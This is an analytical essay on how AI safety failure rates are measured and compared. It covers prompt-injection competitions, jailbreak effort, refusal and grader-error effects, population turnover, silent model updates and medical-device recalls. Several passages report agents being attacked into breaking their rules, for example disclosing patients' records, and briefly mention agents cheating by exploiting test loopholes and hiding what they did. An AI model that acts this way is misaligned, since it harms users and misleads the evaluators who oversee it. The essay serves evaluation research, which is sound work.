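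The Frontier Hazard Tracker's prompt-injection figures already account for repeated attempts, because they measure how often a model gave way within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% per attack. With a cut-off of 20%, Nemotron would then fail on the 15-attack rate but pass on the per-attack rate.

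The failure rate depends on the kind of attack as well as the number of attempts. CAISI's strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but after a red-teaming exercise with the UK's AISI, the best new attack designed for that model worked 81% of the time on the same agent. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, found that closed models ranked differently when attackers could continue the conversation than when they had to succeed with a single message.

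VentureBeat gives an example of two published numbers that can't be directly compared, a robustness score of 0.963 and an attack success rate of 31.5%. The first covers known attacks on one type of interface. The second is a per-attempt rate across 129 browser environments, against an attacker who adapted to what the model did. The numbers therefore don't show that the second system is more than eight times as vulnerable, as a reader might conclude after subtracting 0.963 from 1 to get 3.7%.

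### When every system fails

The failure share can be far from the attempt-level rate, as a public competition in 2025 showed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated deployments. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, an attempt-level rate of 3.4%. All 22 models failed, so the failure share was 100%.

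The Decoder's headline, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, gives the share of agents that failed at least once. The article's chart shows attack success rates of 1.5% to 6.7% for individual models, but the article also says that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average. An average across models can't be higher than the highest model's rate, so the 12.7% must have a different denominator from the chart. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about results from the same competition platform, Zou gives both a 100% success rate and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats (4%).

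A follow-up competition suggests where such differences come from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chats, in which a participant tries an attack and sees how the agent responds, from submissions, in which the participant asks for the result to be graded. Participants tended to submit the attempts that seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The gap between 3.4% and 12.7% in the earlier competition may have a similar explanation.

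Again, every model failed. Dziemian (2026), announcing the results for Gray Swan, which ran the competition, wrote that "no model came out clean". With so many attempts, no other outcome was likely. If participants had divided their chats evenly, each of the 13 models would have faced about 21,000. By the formula above, a model would have needed a failure rate of about 1 in 30,000 to have an even chance of getting through that many without failing. The lowest rate in the competition was 1 in 200, for Claude Opus 4.5.

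The attempt-level rates are much more informative. They ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, or about 200 for the first model and 12 for the second. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports both that at least one attack worked on every model and that the models "differed sharply". The second finding is useful to someone choosing between them.

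These rates also have weaknesses. Participants picked their targets freely, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its rate, perhaps because participants had already learned what worked. Attackers in the 2026 competition saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers usually wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

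A failure share can also stay at 100% while safeguards improve. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, but it recorded how long its experts needed. In tests involving requests for help with biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model. For another model, released six months later, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, or about 40 times as long. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in other areas and for open-weight models, so the 40-fold increase isn't an estimate for AI in general.

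When every system fails, it makes sense to measure how much effort it takes to make each one fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A buyer or regulator can still turn such a ranking into the share of systems that fail by choosing a minimum acceptable cost.

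### What one failure proves

The any-failure rule is still useful for showing that a fault exists. One harmful response disproves a claim that a system never gives them, however many safe responses it also gives. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of testing as an "existence proof", which can uncover problems nobody had thought to look for. They object only when people turn the results into rates and compare them.

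The rule also makes sense when one success does lasting damage or when attackers can reuse it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* argues that even a low success rate is worrying because a single exploit can compromise a whole system. Reuse is perhaps the stronger reason. In the 2026 competition, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. An attack that took thousands of attempts to discover may work often for anyone who copies it, so the rate at which people found it understates the danger once it is public.

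If a chatbot occasionally gives bad medical advice at random, knowing how often it does so is far more useful than knowing about one instance. An any-failure rule would give the same verdict to a chatbot that gives bad advice in one of a thousand conversations and one that gives it in half of them.

A clean record proves less than a single failure does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. If the attempts were independent, a model that fails 1.5% of the time would still withstand all 200 about one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore use roughly 3/k as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after k attempts without a failure. After 20 clean attempts the limit is about 14% (3/k is a little too high for small k), so a developer can make a clean record much easier to get by running a short test.

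A report that counts a system as failing after any single failure should therefore also give the number of attempts. Reported that way, the result is a sensible trigger for fixing something, but I would not use it to rank systems or follow a trend.

### Refusals, non-answers and discarded runs

Some responses are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, because the system refuses, returns nothing or breaks off halfway. The tester can count them as passes, count them as failures or leave them out. Leaving them out shrinks the denominator, which gives a higher failure rate than counting them as passes.

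How to count a refusal depends on the test. If a prompt asks for help with an attack, a refusal is a pass. If a prompt comes from someone in distress, a flat refusal could be a failure. In a test of factual accuracy, a refusal avoids a false statement but doesn't help the user.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings on 27 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Claude models refused up to 70% of the time in tests of hallucination (stating something false as fact). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but gave more false answers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

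When refusal rates differ that much, which system looks better can depend on the denominator. As a made-up example, suppose a cautious system and a talkative one each get 100 questions.

| System | Refusals | False answers | False answers per question | False answers per answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 70 | 6 | 6% | 20% |
| Talkative | 0 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

Under a 10% cut-off, the cautious system passes if its failures are divided by the number of questions but fails if they are divided by the number of answers. The talkative system fails either way. The rate per question is closer to what a user will encounter, while the rate per answer shows how far to trust the answers the system gives. Publishing the number of refusals lets readers calculate both rates.

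Trends have the same problem. In another invented example, a chatbot is asked 100 questions each year. It gives 20 false answers and 40 refusals in the first year, then 30 false answers and no refusals in the second. False answers have risen from 20% to 30% of all questions but fallen from 33% to 30% of the questions it answered. A journalist could report either a sharp deterioration or a slight improvement.

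Testers of agents must also decide how to count runs in which the system cheats. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, and in 100 runs it completes the task honestly 30 times, exploits a loophole in the test 20 times and fails 50 times (invented numbers). The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 38% (30/80) if the tester discards those runs. The tester should report all three figures, which would be almost the same for a model that hardly ever cheats but could be very far apart for one that cheats as often as Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash did on Gray Swan's benchmark.

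Testers also need a rule for technical faults. If a tool breaks and the agent can't finish a harmful task, counting the run as a pass gives the agent credit for the fault. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic acknowledged that its setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly in tasks with external tools. Testers can reasonably discard broken runs if they decide what counts as broken before seeing the results and report how many runs they discarded for each system.

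Even routine removal of duplicates changes the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack once if the same person sent it twice to the same model in the same scenario. This stops one person's repetition from dominating the data, but it also means that the 3.2% isn't the success rate of an attacker who keeps sending the same message.

### How grader errors change the rate

Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when real failures are rare. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of real failures it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of safe responses it wrongly flags. If a is the true failure rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester will observe on average as

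observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a grader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% scores 10,000 responses, of which 1% are real failures (these numbers are invented). It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 297 of the 9,900 safe responses. The observed failure rate is therefore 387 in 10,000, or 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. About 77% of the flags are false, even though the grader classifies about 97% of the responses correctly.

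The base rate explains this. Safe responses outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the safe ones produces more flags than the real failures do. If half the responses were failures, the same grader would flag 46.5% of them all, which is slightly too low. For this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true failure rate is about 23%. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones, which makes systems look more alike than they are.

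A tester who knows the grader's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (3.87% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), which gives 1%. When failures are rare, the result is sensitive to the assumed FPR. If the FPR were 2%, the answer would be 2.1%, and if it were 4%, the answer would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. A negative result means there were fewer flags than the assumed FPR alone would produce. Estimating an FPR of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 responses that people have confirmed as safe, which many testers won't have.

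False flags do much more damage under an any-failure rule, where a single flagged response means the system fails. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system tested on 100 prompts has a 95% chance of failing (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). To bring that down to 5%, the grader could wrongly flag only about 1 safe response in 2,000.

Raising the cut-off makes safe systems less likely to fail, but it also makes unsafe ones more likely to pass. If a system fails only when at least eight of its 100 responses are flagged, a perfectly safe system fails about 1% of the time, but one that gives harmful responses to 5% of prompts fails less than half the time.

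It is usually better for a person to check every flag. In the example, the person reads 387 responses instead of 10,000 and confirms the 90 real failures among them. This check doesn't find the 10 failures that the grader missed, but dividing the confirmed rate of 0.9% by the TPR of 90% gives the true rate of 1%. An any-failure verdict seems hard to justify without this check, since it may depend on a single response.

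Checking only some of the grader's decisions can bias the results. In the 2025 agent competition, an automated grader made the initial decisions, and human experts could review appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal when the grader rejected an attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one, so appeals would have corrected missed failures more often than false ones. When the researchers later selected attacks for a benchmark, they applied a stricter automated grader first.

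Graders also have cut-offs. In the 2026 competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. To count as a success, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues chose 7 based on earlier competitions and say it "was not empirically tuned" on the new data. A different cut-off would have changed the count of successes for every model.

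Using one grader for all systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. If the cut-off is a 50% failure rate, the grader's errors alone cause the first system to pass and the second to fail.

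Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when grading. They recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system, which requires people to label a sample of each system's responses, including some that the grader did not flag.

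The prompts can also create false failures. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the evaluation of 17 jailbreaking methods and found that some were innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A grader that flags every helpful answer to such a list will fail systems for behaving properly. The correction for grader error won't remove this problem if the people who label the sample also treat every such answer as harmful.

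## Separating better or worse systems from a changed population

Suppose 40% of AI systems fail a safety test one year and 46% fail the same test the next. Existing systems may have become less safe, or developers may have released many unsafe new systems or withdrawn some of the safest. A tester who kept each system's results can calculate how much each change contributed to the increase.

### Listing and re-testing the systems

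The tester first lists the systems deployed at each date, using the same counting unit and population frame. Systems on both lists are survivors, those only on the later list are entrants, and those only on the earlier list are leavers. If the frame changed between dates, for example from a ranking of popular apps to Hugging Face, more than a million models that already existed at the first date would wrongly count as entrants.

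The tester then re-tests every survivor and tests the entrants for the first time. Reusing a survivor's old result would assume that the system hasn't changed, which is what the re-test is meant to check. It is usually too late to test the leavers again, so their results have to come from the first date.

Here is an invented case in which the number of systems doubles:

| Group | Systems | Failing at the first date | Failing at the later date |
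| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 20 (25%) |
| Leavers | 20 | 14 (70%) | Not deployed |
| Entrants | 120 | Not deployed | 72 (60%) |
| All deployed systems | 100, then 200 | 40 (40%) | 92 (46%) |

The number of failing survivors fell by six, but the tester should also count how many changed in each direction. If six went from fail to pass and none went the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If 15 went from fail to pass and nine from pass to fail, the net improvement is still six, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. Systems close to the cut-off, as My AI was in CCDH's test, can switch verdicts without having changed.

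### Splitting the change into three parts

Economists face the same problem when they measure the average productivity of a country's firms. The average rises if firms improve, but also if unproductive firms close or productive ones open. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, give a formula for separating these effects. Adapted to failure shares, it is

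change = (survivors' later share − survivors' earlier share) + entrants' weight × (entrants' share − survivors' later share) + leavers' weight × (survivors' earlier share − leavers' share)

The entrants' weight is their fraction of all systems at the later date, here 120/200 or 0.6. The leavers' weight is their fraction at the first date, 20/100 or 0.2.

The formula follows from writing each overall share as the survivors' share plus an adjustment for the other group. At the first date, that is 32.5% + 0.2 × (70% − 32.5%) = 40%. At the later date, it is 25% + 0.6 × (60% − 25%) = 46%. Subtracting the first line from the second gives three parts:

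- Survivors: 25 − 32.5 = −7.5 percentage points
- Entrants: 0.6 × (60 − 25) = +21 points
- Leavers: 0.2 × (32.5 − 70) = −7.5 points

Together, these changes raised the failure rate by 6 points, from 40% to 46%. The systems already in use became safer on the whole, and the ones that disappeared were mostly unsafe, but the new systems raised the rate by more than those two changes lowered it.

The survivors' part is the change the tester would have found if no system had arrived or left. The entrants' part is positive because they raised the later share, and its size is how much that share would fall if they were taken off the list. The leavers had raised the earlier share by 7.5 points, so their departure lowers the total by that much.

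It matters that the entrants are compared with the survivors at the later date and the leavers with the survivors at the first date. Melitz and Polanec argue that older methods go wrong by comparing every group with a single benchmark. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) use the overall average at the first date, which would be 40% here, and Griliches and Regev (1995) use the midpoint of the two overall averages, which would be 43%. Applying all three methods to the invented case gives quite different answers:

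| Method | Survivors | Entrants | Leavers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melitz and Polanec | −7.5 | +21 | −7.5 | +6 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | 0 | +12 | −6 | +6 |
| Griliches and Regev | +1.2 | +10.2 | −5.4 | +6 |

Six more survivors now pass, but with a single benchmark the survivors seem to have made no difference or even made things slightly worse. This is because their share of all systems fell from 80% to 40%. Survivors fail less often than average, so their smaller weight raises the overall share that fails, and the older methods add this effect to the survivors' part. Both methods then separate the improvement within survivors (−6 and −4.5 points) from the effect of their smaller weight, but a reader who sees only the three main parts would miss the improvement.

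The choice of method also makes a large difference with real data. Melitz and Polanec applied the three methods to Slovenian manufacturing, where labour productivity rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale between 1995 and 2000. New firms were less productive than surviving firms at every date examined. Yet their contribution to the growth was 9.9 points under Foster and colleagues' method and 4.1 points under Griliches and Regev's, compared with −2.25 points under Melitz and Polanec's.

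None of these methods can account for a system that appears and disappears between the two dates, because it is on neither list. This could be a serious gap for altered copies of open-weight models, which anyone can upload and delete within weeks. Testing more often narrows the gap but costs more.

### What happens when use counts

The 120 entrants make up most of the later list, but hardly anyone may be using them. Suppose the survivors account for 90% of all use at the first date and 95% at the later date, and that use is unrelated to failing within each group. The usage-weighted shares are then

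first date: 0.90 × 32.5% + 0.10 × 70% = 36.3%

later date: 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 60% = 26.8%

The usage-weighted share falls by 9.5 points, while the plain share rises by 6. The same formula works with usage weights in place of the fractions of systems. The survivors still lower the share by 7.5 points, the leavers lower it by 3.75, and the entrants now raise it by only 1.75 because they have 5% of use. The entrants would have needed about 32% of all use for the usage-weighted share to rise.

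The assumption that use is unrelated to failing probably won't hold in practice. Suppose four survivors each have a quarter of the survivors' total use and one of them fails, so their usage-weighted share is 25%. If people then move away from the failing system until it has 10% of the use, the usage-weighted share drops to 10%. Users are safer, though none of the four systems has changed. Melitz and Polanec handle this by dividing the survivors' part into the change in their plain share, which is zero here, and the change in the gap between their usage-weighted and plain shares, which is −15 points.

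### Composition effects and Simpson's paradox

When an average changes because different things are being averaged, statisticians call it a composition effect. In an extreme form known as Simpson's paradox, every group moves in one direction and the total moves in the other. The case of the 80 survivors is closely related but isn't strictly an example, because the entrants and leavers each exist at only one date and so have no trend of their own. Grouping systems by type can produce a true example (these numbers are also invented):

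| Type of system | Failing at the first date | Failing at the later date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream products | 24 of 80 (30%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Altered copies | 16 of 20 (80%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

Both types improved, yet the overall share rose by 12 points because altered copies went from a fifth of all systems to three fifths.

One remedy is to hold the mix of systems fixed, as epidemiologists do when they adjust death rates for an ageing population. If mainstream products still made up 80% of systems at the later date, the overall share would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 70%, or 34%, down from 40%. This adjusted share is better for judging whether systems of a given type have become safer, but it leaves out the spread of altered copies, which may matter more.

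How much of a change in the failure rate is attributed to better or worse systems, rather than to a changed population, depends on how the tester groups the systems. A tester with many possible groupings can often find one that supports a preferred conclusion. It is therefore best to choose the groups before seeing the results and to publish the numbers for each group, so that others can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of systems.

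### Panels, cohorts and chained indices

A simpler approach, called a fixed panel, is to test the same systems every time. It cleanly measures whether those systems have changed, but it leaves out new entrants. In the case with 80 survivors, a panel of only those survivors would show the failure rate falling from 32.5% to 25% and would omit the 72 newcomers that failed.

Panels also shrink as developers withdraw products. If the tester first reported on all 100 original systems and later on only the 80 that remained, the failure share would appear to fall from 40% to 25%. Half of that 15-point fall would come from the withdrawal of the other 20 systems. The tester should compare the remaining 80 systems' results with their own results at the first date, and report the withdrawn systems separately.

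Comparing release cohorts shows whether new systems are safer than earlier ones were when they were new. The tester groups systems by release date and tests each group at the same age, perhaps within a month of release. The 60% failure share among the 120 entrants is higher than the original 40%, but the original systems were older when tested, and developers had already had time to fix some of them. A fair comparison would need the failure share of last year's releases at the time of their release. Even that comparison would be weak evidence about the systems people use now, since old products can stay popular for years.

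A chained index lets new systems join the comparison gradually. For each pair of consecutive dates, the tester takes the systems deployed at both and divides the share that failed at the later date by the share that failed at the earlier one. The tester then multiplies these ratios together. Statistics offices use a similar method for prices, because the goods on sale keep changing.

In the invented case, the first ratio is 25/32.5, or 0.77. Suppose 180 of the 200 systems are still deployed a year later, and the number failing among those 180 drops from 81 to 72. The second ratio is 72/81, or 0.89. An index that starts at 100 therefore falls to 77 and then 68. The 120 entrants affect the second ratio, which they would not do in a fixed panel, but the index never includes their high failure share on arrival.

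This can make the index badly misleading. In a hypothetical market, 100 new systems arrive every year, and 60% of them fail. A year later, developers have reduced that batch's failure share to 25%, and the year after that they withdraw the whole batch. After the first year or two, the market always contains 100 new systems and 100 older ones, so the overall failure share stays at 42.5%. But the index compares only systems deployed at both of two neighbouring dates, and their failure share drops from 60% to 25%, so the index falls by 58% every year. After three years it has fallen from 100 to about 7, even though the market is no safer.

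For most purposes, the three-part split seems preferable because its parts add up to the actual change and it includes every system on either list. A fixed panel is still useful for frequent checks of individual products, and cohorts are useful for judging whether developers' release standards are improving.

### Silent updates under an unchanged name

All these methods require the tester to recognise the same system at two dates, and a name isn't enough. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure. The developer may have retrained the model, or altered a filter, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, or the rule for choosing which model answers each request.

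Their clearest example of a name outlasting a model is "deepseek-chat", the identifier that other companies' programs use to call DeepSeek's chat model. The name stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten releases. DeepSeek documented those releases, so they weren't strictly silent. But a tester who matched the two lists by name would still have counted it as the same system and might not have retested it.

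Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version of the model it used. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one the company had evaluated for safety. A single rater did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence.

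In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied how often models change behind a fixed name. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, by sending each one the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large shifts.

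There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over more than four months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the original files are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The average across all endpoints was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at random at that rate, about 35% would change at least once in six months, but the real percentage is probably lower because the changes were concentrated at certain providers.

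Chauvin and colleagues had no way to confirm the changes. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a detected change doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe. It also works only where the provider discloses these probabilities, as providers did for 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. But hourly checks would cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a tester could use them to decide when to repeat a full safety test.

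Whether an updated system counts as a survivor depends on the counting unit. In a count of products, ChatGPT was a survivor when OpenAI moved it from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in a count of versions, GPT-4 would be a leaver and GPT-5 an entrant. The choice can move much of the change from one column to another. If the six survivors that improved in the invented case did so because their developers replaced the model, and nothing about the other 74 changed, a count of versions would record the six old models as leavers and their replacements as entrants.

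| Counting unit | Survivors | Entrants | Leavers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | −7.5 | +21 | −7.5 | +6 |
| Dated version | 0 | +19 | −13 | +6 |

If each version is counted as a separate system, none of the versions that remained in use improved, and the benefit of the replacements appears as worse versions leaving and better ones entering. Both splits are correct, but counting by product is more useful to people who use the products, and counting by version is more useful to someone asking whether developers repair existing models or replace them.

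The company that hosts a model can also affect the results. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a tester who switched from OpenAI's API to Azure between test dates could mistake the filters' effect for an improvement in the model. A model can also remain available on one service after another retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

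Testers can limit these problems by recording the exact version, host, settings and date for every test. They can also keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own computers and test it both times. If its verdict changes even though its files and settings haven't, the cause is probably chance or a change in the test.

Medical regulators handle changing systems more formally. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), AI devices are expected to change over their lifetime, and manufacturers can now submit a plan describing future modifications and how they will assess them. They can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA knows what kinds of change to expect, but a device may still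 behave differently from one year to the next under the same entry on its list.

### Time at risk

Some failure figures build up over time, such as the share of models that anyone has ever jailbroken or the share of products with a reported incident. New systems look safer than they are on these measures because they have had less time at risk, meaning time exposed to the possibility of failure. A single test that gives every system the same prompts on the same day doesn't have this problem.

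Medical device recalls are a good example because the dates are public. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched in November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, and found recalls for 60, or 6.3%. They also estimated that 96.6% of devices avoid a recall for one year after clearance, 93.5% for three years and 91.8% for five years, so an estimated 8.2% are recalled within five years. The 6.3% share is lower because many of the 950 devices hadn't been on the market for nearly that long.

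The estimate comes from a standard method called Kaplan-Meier, which counts each device only for as long as anyone could have observed it:

share without a recall = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of devices still under observation at the start of each period, and d is the number recalled during it. Suppose a list has 100 devices and manufacturers recall three in the devices' first year (invented numbers). Of the other 97, 50 are only a year old. Manufacturers recall two of the remaining 47 in their second year. The estimated share without a recall after two years is 0.97 × (1 − 2/47), or about 93%, so about 7% have been recalled. Dividing the five recalls by all 100 devices would give 5%.

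The FDA's list has grown quickly. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* reports that the cumulative number of authorisations passed 500 in 2022 and 1,000 in 2024, and that the FDA added 331 in 2025. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a total of 1,614 by June 2026, of which 977 (60.5%) dated from January 2023 or later.

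Growth like this can lower the recalled share by itself. If the FDA had added 331 new devices to Lee and colleagues' 950 all at once, the share would have dropped immediately from 6.3% to 4.7% (60/1,281), because none of the new devices would have had time to be recalled. Recalls of those devices would come later, but a list that keeps growing fast always has many recent entries. Suppose every device followed the recall pattern that Lee and colleagues found. If all the devices on a list were five years old, the recalled share would be 8.2%. If three quarters were one year old and the rest were five, it would be 4.6%, even though the risk for each device at each age was the same.

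Dividing recalls by device-years, meaning the total time all the devices have been on the market, doesn't fully solve the problem. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year after clearance, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. When a list grows fast, the share of devices ever recalled falls because newer devices have had less time to be recalled, but recalls per device-year rise because more of the devices are in their riskiest year. A journalist could describe the same growing list as getting safer or more dangerous, depending on the denominator.

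The safest comparison is between devices of the same age. For example, a tester could compare the share of 2021 devices recalled within a year with the same share for 2023 devices, leaving out any device that hasn't been on the market for a year. This method excludes later failures. A Kaplan-Meier estimate uses more of the data, but it assumes that new devices will fare as older ones did at the same age. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 as a limitation.

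*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, by the end of August 2024. Lee and colleagues searched less than three months later, so the gap between 4.8% and their 6.3% probably reflects differences in how the two teams' data matched devices to recalls more than a rise in recalls. For the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days. This median is probably too low, because the list is growing fast and slow recalls of recent devices haven't happened yet.

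The mix of device types also affects the share of devices recalled. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. If developers released a lot of standalone software and few combined devices, the overall share would fall even after every device had been on the market for five years. Someone studying the trend therefore has to compare devices of the same type and age.

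### When new systems are a real increase in risk

The entrants' part of the change is as real as the survivors' part. In the invented case, the number of failing systems more than doubled, from 40 to 92.

But some entrants are artefacts, such as a system that was in use all along but missing from the first list, or an old product with a new name. Duplicates can cause even larger errors. Suppose 60 of the 72 failing entrants turn out to be re-uploads of one altered model. Counting that model once leaves 61 entrants, of which 13 fail, and makes the overall result 33 failures among 141 systems. The failure share then falls from 40% to 23% instead of rising to 46%. For a fair comparison, the tester would also have to remove duplicates from the first list.

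A single genuinely new unsafe system can matter a great deal for deliberate misuse if it is more capable than any unsafe system already available, even if it barely changes the share of systems that fail. A new agent that acts on harmful instructions can also matter a great deal if earlier systems could only write about them.

For harm to ordinary users, the main concern is whether entrants take use away from safer systems. If an unsafe new chatbot attracts people who previously used a safe one, their risk rises even if every surviving system has improved. In the invented case, entrants with 40% of all use would raise the usage-weighted share from 36.3% to 39%. An unsafe system could also increase total harm by reaching people who had never used a chatbot, such as young children. That wouldn't necessarily raise the usage-weighted share, which doesn't depend on the total number of AI users.

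## Keeping results comparable when the tests change

Testers can work out how much of a change in the failure share comes from existing systems and how much from new ones only if they give every system the same test at both dates. They can rarely keep a test suite unchanged for long, and a new suite can shift the failure share more than any change in the systems themselves.

### Why test suites have to change

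Old prompts become too easy for newer models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, includes results for the company's standard set of requests for forbidden content. The model had a perfect score in six of eight categories and an unsafe rate of 1.2% in its worst. A test on which every recent model does this well can't show whether the next one is safer.

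Test prompts may also end up in a model's training data, as Yu and colleagues warn, because developers train models on much of the internet. A model can then pass the test without being any safer on new requests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that uses test data developers can't see. Secret prompts stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check how good they are.

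An old test suite may also fail to cover new uses and concerns. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, adds tests for users under 18. Under an any-failure rule, adding test categories can raise the share of systems that fail, just as adding prompts does.

### How a bridging run works

A bridging run puts the same systems through the old and the new suite. Suppose 30% of systems fail the old suite in year 1 and 55% fail the new suite in year 2. The tester then fills in the other two cells of this table (all the numbers are invented):

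| Systems | Old suite | New suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 30% | 50% |
| Year 2 | 32% | 55% |

The published failure rate rose 25 points, from 30% in year 1 to 55% in year 2. Running the year 2 systems on the old suite gives 32%, so by this comparison the change of suite accounts for 23 points (55 − 32) and the change in systems for 2 (32 − 30). Running the year 1 systems on the new suite gives 50%, so by this comparison the change of suite accounts for 20 points (50 − 30) and the change in systems for 5 (55 − 50).

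Both splits are arithmetically correct. They differ because the year 2 systems do 2 points worse than the year 1 systems on the old suite but 5 points worse on the new one. Perhaps the later systems are less safe at tasks the new suite covers, such as acting as an agent.

A leak could produce the same pattern. If developers trained the year 2 systems on the old prompts, the 32% failure rate on the old suite might have been 40% without the leak. The suite would then account for 15 points and the systems for 10. A tester who suspects a leak should rely more on the new suite.

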